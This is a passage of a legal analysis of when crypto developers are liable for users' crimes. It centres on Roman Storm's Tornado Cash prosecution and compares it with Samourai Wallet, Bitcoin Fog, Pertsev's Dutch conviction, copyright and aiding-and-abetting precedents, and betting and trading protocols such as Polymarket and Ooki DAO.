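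Storm's lawyers argued that prosecutors should have disclosed any similar material in his case. Prosecutors said they had none about Tornado Cash and had never asked FinCEN for its opinion. Failla doubted that the views of two senior employees mattered, and told the defence she was not persuaded that custody was as important as it claimed.

L33tz reports that she later barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN at trial because registration was no longer in dispute. This follows from her reading of the statute, under which control is irrelevant and so are FinCEN's views about it. However, developers had relied on FinCEN's 2019 guidance for years, and the jury had to judge Storm's state of mind without hearing about that guidance.

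A standard jury instruction might have helped the prosecution less than her ruling did. At Goklu's trial in Brooklyn, the judge adopted the government's own instruction that a money transmitting business is one that, for a fee, "accepts" money or a substitute "for transfer". That wording could help a defendant who never accepted the money. But Goklu's charges included failing to register, so the FinCEN definition mattered in his case in a way it no longer did in Storm's.

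### The Storm trial

Jury selection began on 14 July 2025. Prosecutors said Tornado Cash had processed more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and made more than $12 million in profit for its three founders. They argued that the founders kept running and promoting it after learning that criminals, including the Lazarus Group, were using it.

Mosley, one of the prosecutors, told jurors in opening statements that Storm was "running and profiting from a giant washing machine for dirty money", according to CoinGeek. Mosley promised to show them a photograph of Storm at a conference, wearing a T-shirt with a washing machine and the Tornado Cash logo. The shirt is evidence of how Storm marketed the mixer, and perhaps of what he thought of its users, but not of whether he transferred anyone's money.

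The evidence about the website was more relevant. The founders paid Infura, a cloud service for Ethereum applications, to keep the site working, and they continued to update it. In 2022 they added a Chainalysis tool that blocked sanctioned addresses from using the site. Prosecutors dismissed the tool as "window dressing" because people could still reach the pools in other ways. The defence presented it as a real attempt to comply.

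Both descriptions are partly convincing. The block applied to the part of the system the founders could change, as one would expect if they could not change the rest. But it also shows that they could choose whom the website served, which weakens the claim that they had merely published code.

Prosecutors also used emails from a lawyer for BitMart, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been robbed. The lawyer asked Storm to help recover money that had allegedly gone through Tornado Cash, and Storm answered that he did not control the pools. At the April 2026 hearing, Arad called this a lie, saying Storm controlled "the Tornado Cash protocol as a whole". But Storm seems to have been right as far as the lawyer's request went, because controlling the website would not have let him take back a deposit.

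The defence argued that Tornado Cash was privacy software with lawful uses, that users kept control of their money, and that Storm had made no agreement with criminals. His lawyer Brian Klein later said that at most 15% of the money was criminal. That is roughly consistent with the government's figure of $1 billion, which is about 14% of the $7 billion that the Treasury said had passed through the mixer by August 2022.

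Klein also said that Storm never earned fees from the relayer registry. This is consistent with the $12 million figure, because the founders could profit from TORN without collecting a fee on any withdrawal. How they profited affects how easily they can be described as being in the business of transferring money under Section 1960. A remittance company charges for each transfer, while the founders' income was tied to transfers less directly, through the value of TORN.

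The jury deliberated for almost a week, according to Foley. On 6 August 2025 it convicted Storm on the Section 1960 count and deadlocked on the other two. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) has only a guilty or not guilty line for each count, so it doesn't show whether jurors thought the relayers, the website or the pools transferred the funds. That will make the verdict harder to assess if a higher court accepts only part of the government's theory.

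The conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Failla refused a request to jail Storm immediately. According to the DeFi Education Fund, she said the "stability of the verdict is very much in play" and called the Section 1960 count perhaps the most interesting legally.

### The acquittal motion

In his motion of 30 September 2025, Storm asks Failla to acquit him on all three counts, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. A judge deciding such a motion views the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asks whether any reasonable jury could convict, which makes it hard to reargue the facts. But the meaning of "transferring" is a question of law, so Failla could still change her mind about control.

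The defence filed a 103-page memorandum, prosecutors filed a 105-page opposition in November, and the defence filed a 59-page reply in December, according to Blockworks and Lee (2026), in *After Tornado Cash Trial Roman Storm 59 page Motion for Acquittal*. But the parties barely discussed money transmission at the hearing on 9 April 2026, according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Much of the argument was about venue (whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right place) and about what Storm had done that was criminal.

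Arad accepted that developing and running Tornado Cash was not illegal in itself. Failla asked when liability began. Arad answered that every step Storm took to further the service was a criminal act, apparently meaning every step after Storm knew enough about its criminal use. This did not satisfy Failla, who said that some of the people who benefit when Microsoft improves Windows are criminals, so an update that helps good and bad users equally cannot be enough for liability.

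She was sceptical of the defence too. When Klein called the website a "neutral tool", she said she had not seen that argument in case law. She also rejected his suggestion that prosecutors were punishing Storm for mere negligence, because they had pointed to things he did, such as paying for hosting, as well as things he failed to do.

Her questions suggest that she might find the evidence of criminal purpose too weak while keeping her view on control. An acquittal on that basis would help Storm, but later developers would still face the same broad definition of money transmission.

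On 25 August Failla moved the retrial on the two deadlocked counts from 26 October 2026 to 26 April 2027, and she had still not ruled on the acquittal motion, The Block reported the next day. If she lets the conviction stand, Storm can appeal to the Second Circuit, where *Goklu* leaves him room to argue that transmission requires control.

### Samourai Wallet

The Samourai Wallet case involved more central control than Tornado Cash, but the company still had no custody of users' bitcoin and could not take it. Users of its mixer, Whirlpool, kept their own private keys. The company's server combined several users' payments into one bitcoin transaction, which each of them had to approve. The company charged fees and could have stopped arranging mixes by turning off the server.

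In April 2024 New York prosecutors charged the founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, with conspiring to launder money and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. On 30 July 2025, near the end of Storm's trial, both pleaded guilty to the second charge, admitting that the business had transmitted criminal proceeds. In return, prosecutors dropped the laundering charge, which carried up to 20 years. That November, Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to the maximum five years and Hill to four.

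President Trump said in December 2025 that he would look at a pardon for Rodriguez, who began his sentence that month without one. Clemency could free the two men, but it would not show that they were right about the law.

The guilty pleas do not establish that they were wrong, either. A defendant who faces 25 years on two charges has good reason to accept a maximum of five, even with a reasonable argument about custody. Because of the pleas, no appeals court has considered whether a company transfers funds when it coordinates a mix but cannot take the money. Liability is easier to argue here than in Storm's case, because each Whirlpool mix needed a server that the founders ran.

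### Bitcoin Fog, custody and the place of trial

Bitcoin Fog was an older, custodial mixer, like Blender.io. The government says the mixer processed close to $336 million, including $78 million linked to darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell illegal goods. In 2024 a jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of money laundering conspiracy and unlicensed money transmission for running the mixer, and he received a 12.5-year sentence, according to The Rage.

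Most of what makes Storm's case difficult is absent when a mixer's operator holds customers' money. Whoever ran Bitcoin Fog accepted customers' money and sent money back, so the business met both steps of FinCEN's definition. It was also the kind of anonymizing service FinCEN had described in 2019. Such an operator can refuse a deposit, keep records or return stolen funds, so it is reasonable to expect them to follow the rules for financial businesses. Nobody could do those things for Tornado Cash's immutable pools.

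Sterlingov's main defence was that he had used Bitcoin Fog but had not run it. Prosecutors relied on blockchain tracing and other forensic evidence to connect him to it. On 25 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found that evidence sufficiently reliable and upheld his conviction, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports. The ruling is of little help to prosecutors in cases about non-custodial software, where the developer's identity is often public and the dispute is over what the developer did.

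The ruling is more relevant to venue. The Constitution entitles defendants to a trial where the crime took place, a rule that is hard to apply to an online service with users everywhere. Police arrested Sterlingov, a Swedish national, in Los Angeles. Prosecutors tied his case to Washington partly through undercover agents there who had put bitcoin through the mixer. The D.C. Circuit held that the government had adequately connected his conduct to the District, so an operator can face trial in a city without having worked there.

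Storm lived in Washington State, and his case has less direct connections to New York. Prosecutors pointed to investors in New York, a hacker who had used Tornado Cash, BitMart's lawyer, and Infura's account at a Manhattan bank. The defence replied that the investors were irrelevant, that the hacker had not used the mixer for anything illegal, and that Storm had paid Infura in cryptocurrency, so the payments did not go through the bank.

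In a conspiracy case, a single act in the district by any member can establish venue if it furthers the plan. Klein argued that the Infura payments did not count because people could use the pools without the website. Failla asked whether an act had to be essential, and seemed to doubt it. But the Second Circuit also considers whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen a connection to the district. That is harder to show when the connection is a supplier's bank account than when it is a customer whose money the defendant's own service accepts and returns.

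If Storm wins on venue, prosecutors could still bring the charges again in a district with a better connection to his work. In *Smith v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government may retry a defendant after a trial in the wrong place.

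## When do users' crimes become the developer's?

In August 2025, a jury convicted Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm of a money transmission offense but could not agree on whether he had also conspired to launder money or violate sanctions. Prosecutors had plenty of evidence that he knew criminals were using the software, but much less that he had joined in their crimes. American courts usually require more than knowledge before they hold the maker of a widely used product responsible for what its users do. A Dutch court was stricter, convicting co-founder Alexey Pertsev because he had knowingly accepted the risk of laundering.

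### What the developer knew or wanted

Lawyers rank states of mind roughly by how blameworthy they are. The examples below concern a developer whose file-transfer program some people use to send stolen data.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Should have known of a serious risk, but did not | The author never considers that thieves might use the program |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious and unjustified risk, and goes ahead anyway | The author realizes that thieves will probably use it, and releases it with no safeguards |
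| Wilful blindness | Believes something is very probably true, and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | The author suspects one customer of theft and deletes all complaints about that customer unread |
| Knowledge | Is aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | The customer admits the theft, and the author keeps serving him |
| Purpose | Wants the result | The author adds a feature to help the customer escape detection |

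In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge when a patent owner accuses someone of inducing infringement, but recklessness and negligence cannot (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

Knowledge can also be general or specific. A developer of any popular program can be sure that some of its users are criminals. That is very different from knowing that a particular gang will use it tomorrow to move the money from a particular theft. Much of the disagreement in these cases is about whether general knowledge is enough for liability, and whether it becomes enough when the developer keeps improving the product.

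### Conspiracy, aiding and abetting, and inducement

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Two people who agree to rob a bank can be guilty of conspiracy even if the police arrest them before they reach the bank. Each must know the plan's basic aim and intend to help achieve it.

Aiding and abetting means helping someone commit a crime and intending them to succeed. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder for a break-in aids the burglary, even without agreeing to share the takings.

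Inducement means actively encouraging others to break the law. A shop that advertises a copying machine as a way to get free films induces its customers to infringe copyright. In criminal law, inducing a crime is one way to aid and abet it, but in copyright and patent law, inducement is a separate basis for civil liability.

Suppliers are hard to fit into these categories because they often know what a customer is doing without caring whether it succeeds. At the April 2026 hearing on Storm's acquittal motion, his lawyer Keri Axel cited a Prohibition-era case about a vendor who sold sugar to an illegal distillery. She argued that the vendor, who knew about the distillery, could not be a conspirator without a stake in it, according to Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today*.

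The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). A drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine by mail than his patients could have needed, and had encouraged large orders with discounts. The Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction. Morphine was a restricted drug, and jurors could infer from the long run of huge sales that the company had joined the doctor's illegal business.

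Mixing software is more like sugar in that anyone may lawfully supply it. But the founders held TORN tokens, so they stood to gain as more people, including thieves, used the mixer, though they had no stake in any particular theft.

### The charges that divided Storm's jury

The federal laundering statute covers, among other things, conducting a transaction with the proceeds of a serious crime while knowing that the money came from crime and that the transaction is designed at least partly to hide the money's source. To prove a laundering conspiracy, prosecutors had to show that Storm agreed with at least one other person to bring about such transactions. For the sanctions count, they had to show that he agreed to violate IEEPA by dealing with the Lazarus Group, and that he did so wilfully, meaning he knew it was unlawful. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison, according to DL News.

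According to DLA Piper, Storm argued before the trial that the indictment described no agreement between him and any criminal. The conspiracy charge could rest instead on an agreement with his co-founders, but prosecutors still had to prove that the founders had agreed to launder money, not just to run a mixer that launderers used.

Prosecutors had a good case on Storm's knowledge, including the emails from BitMart's lawyer and the tool that kept sanctioned addresses off the website. They alleged that he and his partners knew a sanctioned user could get around the tool by first moving money to another wallet, according to the law firm Venable (2025). They also called witnesses who said he could have modified Tornado Cash's code to prevent illicit use. An expert testified that Storm could have added a registry of users, Baydakova reports.

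A registry on the website would have made the mixer less convenient for criminals but would not have kept them out of the immutable pools. It would also have required lawful users to identify themselves to a service they were using for privacy.

According to the DeFi Education Fund's account of his acquittal motion, Storm's main defence is that failing to prevent a crime is not the same as agreeing to help with it. The distinction is sound, because a landlord who does nothing about a tenant's drug dealing may be irresponsible but has not thereby agreed to sell drugs. Prosecutors therefore tried to show that Storm had done more than fail to act.

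At the hearing, the prosecutor Ben Arad pointed to the relayer network that the founders introduced in March 2022. He said it improved anonymity, which was "very helpful to criminals", and increased demand for TORN. He argued that Storm could have made the service "less hospitable" to criminals, or at least walked away from it. Judge Failla asked whether the founders had designed the improvements to help criminals or whether this was only an unfortunate effect. She doubted there was evidence that they had designed them for that purpose.

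Her question and her comparison with Windows updates both concern the difference between knowledge and purpose. A message in which the founders discussed attracting hackers would be much stronger evidence of purpose than improvements to the relayer network.

Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, replied that mixers are legal, so improving one cannot be a crime. That goes too far, because a legal act can still be a step in a crime, as when someone buys a ladder to commit a burglary. Whether the improvements furthered a conspiracy depends on whether the founders had agreed to commit a crime.

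Arad also argued that criminal deposits "dirtied" the innocent ones around them, because the innocent money helped to conceal the stolen money. It did help, but lawful users do not become launderers by making a pool bigger, and the founders also needed a large pool to give lawful users privacy. The concealing effect of a large pool is therefore consistent with both sides' accounts of what the founders wanted.

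The jurors did not explain their deadlock, so it is unclear whether they disagreed about Storm's purpose, the tracing of the money or the place of trial. As of late August 2026, the retrial was still set for 26 April 2027, but it will not take place if Failla first acquits Storm on both counts.

### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

On 14 May 2024 a panel of Dutch judges convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Prosecutors had accused him of laundering $1.2 billion through Tornado Cash. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* quotes a translation of the court's finding that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that ether deposited in the mixer came from crime.

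Under Dutch law, a person has conditional intent if they know that their conduct carries a considerable chance of a harmful result and accept that chance. They need not want the result or know that it will happen. The closest American equivalent is recklessness, which would not normally be enough for a conspiracy conviction.

The court also relied on how the founders had designed the mixer. According to a rough translation in CryptoNewz's *Tornado Cash Developer Appeals Money Laundering Conviction, Seeks Overturning Verdict*, the court said that Tornado Cash "does not pose any barrier" to people who want to launder criminal assets. On this view, designers are responsible for choosing to leave out safeguards. An American jury can also consider missing safeguards, but mainly as evidence of the designer's intent.

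Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, said at a 2026 panel that the court treated the code itself as committing the crime, because the code makes criminal money harder to trace, and then held its developer responsible (DeFi Education Fund, *Can Code Commit a Crime?*). If she is right, that reasoning explains why the court could convict him without finding that he had made any agreement with the hackers.

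De Boer compares Pertsev to a car manufacturer whose product ends up as a getaway car. The comparison is imperfect because a mixer's purpose is to hide where money came from, while cars are only occasionally used to escape the police. But hiding the source of lawful money is not laundering, so a mixer's ordinary function is not a crime either.

Her better argument is about time. People still use the immutable pools, and she asks whether a developer must answer forever for what strangers do with such code. A prosecutor could reply that the developers chose to make the pools immutable when they could already foresee the risk. On that view, giving up control is part of the offence, whereas in the American sanctions case it put the pools beyond the Treasury's reach.

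Pertsev appealed within days to the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). At the time of the 2026 panel, the court had not announced a hearing date, and the moderator hoped for one in 2027. If the appeal judges accept the trial court's approach, a developer in the Netherlands could be criminally liable for releasing a privacy tool with a known risk of serious misuse, even if they didn't want anyone to misuse it.

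### From video recorders to Cox

The US Supreme Court has mostly considered neutral products in civil cases. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film companies argued that Sony was responsible for people copying television programmes with its Betamax video recorder. Sony won by five votes to four. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law that selling an ordinary product is not contributory infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

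The Betamax had such uses. People recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use, and some copyright owners did not object to the recording. Fred Rogers, the children's television host, testified that he was pleased for families to record his show.

File-sharing tested this rule. Napster, an early service, kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers, and a court held in 2001 that it could be liable for failing to use that index to block infringement. Its successors Grokster and StreamCast distributed software without a central index, so they had no control over what people did with it. They argued that *Sony* protected them because the software also had lawful uses.

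The Supreme Court disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that someone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if clear statements or other active steps show that object. As Ochoa explains, the Court relied on three kinds of evidence. The companies had courted former Napster users, a known source of demand for infringement. They had not tried to develop filters. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Court cautioned that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

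*Grokster* matters for immutable software because the companies' lack of control did not protect them from liability. A developer who gives up control may have no later duty to intervene, but can still be liable for releasing the software with an unlawful purpose. Prosecutors had some evidence of all three kinds against Storm, including washing-machine T-shirts, limited safeguards and TORN. The shirts are weaker evidence than a campaign aimed at known infringers, because people who only wanted privacy could also find the joke funny.

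In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an antiterrorism law, alleging that the companies had knowingly let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong, according to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The companies had given the group no special treatment, and their recommendation algorithms handled its posts like anyone else's.

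The Court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. It also found no duty for service providers to cut off customers after learning that they were using the service for illegal purposes. But it left open that someone could help a criminal enterprise so systematically that they aid everything it does. Its example was *Halberstam v. Welch*, an earlier case in which a woman had helped run the business side of her partner's long series of burglaries. A developer who gives one criminal group continuing technical support would be in a position much closer to hers than to Twitter's.

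The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico accused American manufacturers of supplying dealers they knew were selling to drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most suits over criminals' misuse of guns, so Mexico had to allege that the manufacturers had themselves helped dealers break the law. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted. The manufacturers' failure to police independent dealers was not enough, and neither was their production of models that cartel members liked, since lawful buyers liked them too.

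Although this was a civil suit, Kagan used the federal criminal standard for aiding and abetting. Her reasoning therefore applies quite directly to a developer facing that charge, at least if the product is lawful and the developer treats all users alike.

On 25 March 2026 the Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that its customers were sharing music illegally. In two years Cox cut off 32 customers for this and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers.

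All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and internet access has many lawful uses.

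Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with this limit. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent when a provider is "substantially certain" that its help will lead to a wrong and goes ahead anyway. Cox lacked that certainty because a notice identified only an internet connection. Cox could not tell who in a household had shared a song, or whether a neighbour had used the Wi-Fi, and some of its connections served whole hospitals or university residences.

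Ochoa, a law professor, criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not tell which buyers of its recorders were infringing and had no further contact with them, but Cox dealt with its customers every month and could have disconnected them. This objection is strong, and it also applies to Tornado Cash. The immutable pools resemble recorders Sony had already sold, while the website resembles Cox's continuing service. The distinction makes little difference under the majority's test, but it could be decisive under Sotomayor's if the operator knows enough about a particular user.

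*Cox* also has limits within intellectual property law. It did not change vicarious liability, under which someone who can control an infringer and profits directly from the infringement may be liable even without knowing about it. Trademark law's rule is broader than the one in *Cox* and covers suppliers who keep serving someone they have "reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to argue that *Cox* should narrow that rule as well.

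Three months later, on 23 June 2026, the Court ruled against members of the Falun Gong religious movement who claimed that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that China used to find and arrest them. The Court held by six votes to three that judges cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, an old law on international wrongs, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026). It also held, by eight to one, that a separate statute on torture does not cover aiding and abetting, as FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports.

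The plaintiffs in *Cisco v. Doe* lost because neither statute allowed their claims, not because the court found that building such a system is harmless. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how much knowledge or customization would make a developer an accomplice under a law that does cover aiding and abetting.

### Why Storm's lawyers cited Cox

On 2 April 2026, a week after the *Cox* decision, Storm's lawyers drew Judge Failla's attention to it, according to Bitcoinist's *US Prosecutors Reject Tornado Cash Founder’s Defense Amid Push For October Retrial*. Cox knew that particular accounts were infringing, kept serving them to avoid losing revenue, and still won. Storm could argue that if this did not prove intent, neither did running a website for a mixer with many lawful users. L33tz cites an estimate that about 10% of Tornado Cash's volume was criminal. Even at the defence's higher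 figure of 15%, it would be hard to call the mixer a service tailored to crime.

The comparison also has some support in older law. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that an appeals court once described aiding and abetting as "the criminal counterpart to contributory infringement". It would be odd if a person could be imprisoned on weaker evidence of intent than is needed to make a company pay damages.

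Prosecutors answered on 7 April that *Cox* did not apply. The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026) quotes their reasons. They said that Cox had a "robust and 98% effective mechanism" for dealing with known infringement, whereas the Tornado Cash founders had discussed feasible ways to reduce crime and decided against them. They also said that Storm had falsely told victims he had little control, while he and his partners made more than 250 changes to the project's infrastructure.

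The praise for Cox is generous, given how few customers it disconnected. The failure to adopt safeguards is also a weak distinction, because the Court has repeatedly said that such a failure cannot prove intent by itself. The alleged lies could be more damaging, since people sometimes lie to hide a purpose they know is wrong. But what Storm told BitMart's lawyer about the pools seems to have been accurate, so a jury would need to look at exactly what he told each victim.

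Prosecutors have a better argument in the reasoning of *Cox* itself. Thomas was reluctant to expand secondary liability because the Copyright Act does not mention it. But Congress expressly made it a crime to conspire to launder money or violate sanctions, so a judge applying those laws is not inventing a new form of liability. Storm can use *Cox* to argue about what counts as evidence of intent, but its two-part copyright test does not replace the elements of conspiracy.

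### NanoCore: selling to hackers

An earlier prosecution involved much clearer evidence of purpose. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Technicians use similar tools to repair customers' machines, but NanoCore could also steal passwords and secretly turn on a victim's webcam. Its buyers used it to infect or try to infect more than 100,000 computers.

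Huddleston did not break into those computers himself, but in July 2017 he pleaded guilty in a federal court in Virginia to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. He had promoted NanoCore on Hack Forums, a website popular with hackers, and admitted in his plea agreement that he intended buyers to use it maliciously.

Huddleston had also written Net Seal, which let software sellers control who could use their products. One of his customers, Zachary Shames, used it to distribute a program that secretly recorded what people typed. Shames sold the program to about 3,000 people, who used it to infect some 16,000 computers. Licensing software is neutral, so what Huddleston knew about Shames mattered more than the code.

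Before his plea, Huddleston said that NanoCore was meant for lawful users and that he had cut off buyers he learned were hacking people. Storm's lawyers made a similar argument about the sanctions tool. Such measures can be good evidence of a lawful purpose, but they are less convincing when the developer advertises to hackers and sells them a way to spy through victims' webcams.

Marketing is also the clearest difference between the two cases. Huddleston looked for customers on a forum where many people wanted to break into computers, much as Grokster looked for them among former Napster users. Storm's prosecutors have had to rely more on what he kept doing after he learned who some of his users were. But because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether his choice of forum and the program's features would have been enough to convict him without his admission.

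## How has the law treated authors of betting and trading protocols?

Betting law mostly works by licensing. New York's constitution forbids bookmaking and most other gambling, but the state's off-track betting parlours have for years let customers open accounts and bet on horse races by phone, according to Gambling and the Law's *If Betting Is Not A Crime Is It Legal?*. The same bet can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who takes it. It is easy to identify who takes a bet when a bookmaker sets the odds and pays the winners, but harder when a program does both. Section 1960 raises much the same problem about who transfers the money in a mixer.

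American regulators have usually pursued a company or group that still ran part of a betting or trading protocol. When buyers of fraudulent tokens sued the developers of an exchange that anyone could use, the courts ruled for the developers.

### Robert Stuart's bookmaking software

Robert Stuart ran Extension Software, a family company that licensed sports-betting software to bookmakers. He said he sold it only to overseas businesses that could lawfully use it. New York prosecutors charged him with promoting gambling, a felony, because people had used the software to place illegal bets in the state between September 2008 and June 2011, according to Salon's *Software maker faces jail because his product was illegally used* (2013).

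The authorities also relied on how Stuart's customers paid him. Giga Law's *Software Maker Charged with Promoting Gambling* (2013) reports that Extension Software had received about $2.3 million in cash and money orders for its licences, which the authorities called direct proceeds of illegal American bookmaking. Cash is an odd way for a foreign company to pay for software, so the payments were probably better evidence of what Stuart knew than anything in the program.

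Stuart's company replied that it had not known of anyone using the software to take illegal bets in the United States. Stuart added that the program did not take bets. It displayed the sporting events on offer and stored information about wagers, according to *The Soft Spot* (2020), an article on the legal risks for software developers. The distinction is weak, since keeping track of wagers is a large part of a bookmaker's work. But the bookmakers chose their own customers and stood to win or lose on each bet, while Stuart sold licences.

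A 2016 opinion column in HuffPost compares Stuart to someone who sells a deck of cards in Las Vegas that ends up in an illegal poker game elsewhere. It also raises the question of whether it would matter if the cards were useful only for poker. Such cards are closer to Stuart's software, which had one main use, although that use was lawful in many countries.

According to the column, prosecutors offered to charge only one defendant and not seek jail time if the company built a back door into the software that let them see information about its users. Stuart's account, as given by the Blanch Law Firm, which defended him, is harsher. It says prosecutors wanted him to hack into his clients' systems and take gamblers' and bookmakers' passwords. The defendants refused. If Stuart could have installed a back door in software his clients were already using, he had more continuing control over it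 than most developers who publish code have over theirs.

The jury deadlocked, nine to three in favour of acquittal. Prosecutors planned a retrial for September 2016, but it is unclear how the case ended. A hung jury sets no precedent, so the case mainly shows that prosecutors were willing to try the theory and that most of one jury did not accept it.

In an earlier case, New York prosecutors had indicted a betting site's web designer, along with companies that provided its security, servers and software. InternetNews' *New York Hits Internet Gambling Operation* reports that the prosecutor called it the first case to accuse a web designer of "directly participating in a criminal enterprise". A designer who builds a betting site for one client is easier to describe as part of the business than a company that licenses the same program to many clients.

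### Augur and Polymarket

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 75 cents implies a chance of roughly 75%. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, treats many of these contracts as swaps, which only a registered exchange may offer to the public. The CFTC therefore has to work out who is running the exchange, as a betting regulator does.

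Augur, which launched on Ethereum in July 2018, was designed so that its developers did not run a betting market. A non-profit called the Forecast Foundation developed the software, but users created the markets. A market's creator wrote the question, set a fee and named someone to report the result. Holders of a token called REP could dispute that report by staking their tokens on a different answer, and they lost the stake if the final decision went against them.

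Within weeks of the launch, the developers also gave up an emergency switch that let them halt the contracts. Users soon opened markets on when particular public figures would die, and the developers could not remove those markets.

Augur's developers wrote the rules, but they did not choose the questions, hold the stakes or decide who won. The CFTC does not seem to have brought a public case against them. That is weak evidence that their design was lawful, because Augur attracted little trading and a regulator may leave a small market alone for practical reasons.

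Polymarket also ran on smart contracts, but its company did the jobs that Augur left to users. The CFTC set out the facts in a settled order, *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com* (2022). Since June 2020 the company had offered more than 900 markets, with over $130 million in trading. It decided what each market was about and what would count as a yes or a no. If the result was unclear, a committee made up entirely of its own staff decided it.

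The CFTC also addressed the argument that people could trade on the blockchain without the company. It found that only the website identified the event behind each contract. Even an expert who sent instructions straight to a smart contract needed the site, directly or indirectly, to know what the bet was. Tornado Cash's website was much less essential, because a pool works the same way however a user reaches it.

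Custody and profit mattered less. Polymarket did not take custody of users' money, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Event Betting Platform Polymarket to Pay $1.4 Million U.S. Fine*, and the company told the CFTC that it had made no profit from the trades. Its 2% transaction fee went to liquidity providers, who put up tokens for others to trade against, although the company and its employees sometimes acted as liquidity providers. BNN Bloomberg also reports that the platform merely displayed markets that already existed on Ethereum, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the company created them.

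CFTC (2022) announced on 3 January 2022 that Polymarket had agreed to pay $1.4 million and wind down every market that broke the rules. The CFTC had reduced the penalty because the company cooperated. Polymarket settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The findings fairly clearly describe Polymarket as an operator, though, and the CFTC would have had a harder case against someone who wrote the same contracts but left strangers to open the markets.

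### Ooki DAO

From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran a protocol on which users could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held "administrator keys" that let it change the code, pause trading and direct the funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO of voting token holders, later called Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that bZeroX's founders expected the transfer to put the protocol beyond the reach of regulators.

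In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders and sued Ooki DAO itself. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, likely in part because anyone who did would have tied themselves to it, a possibility Blockworks raises in *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the CFTC on 8 June 2023 in his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", a term that includes associations, and he held that the DAO was an association. Pitman reached a similar conclusion about Tornado Cash two months later. Orrick also found that the DAO controlled the protocol through its token holders, who could vote to update the code or suspend trading.

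Orrick found three violations. The DAO had allowed leveraged trading outside a registered exchange, acted as an unregistered futures commission merchant (a type of broker), and not checked its customers' identities. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each violation. He also permanently barred the DAO from breaking the Act and ordered the removal of its website, which he thought might be the only way to make the ban effective.

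Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) quotes the CFTC as calling the decision a "wake-up call" for anyone hoping to get around the law by adopting a DAO structure. However, a default judgment is weak precedent. The DAO did not appear, so Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's well-pleaded factual claims were true.

Four industry groups filed briefs arguing that the token holders' voting rights did not involve the activities the CFTC regulates, such as letting users open positions. Orrick answered that the holders controlled the protocol through its keys.

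That answer would not work against immutable contracts. The founders of bZeroX passed their keys to other people, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash transferred their permission to an address nobody can use. The judgment also applies only to the DAO, and Orrick did not decide whether individual token holders have to pay any of the penalty.

### The 2023 orders and a dissent

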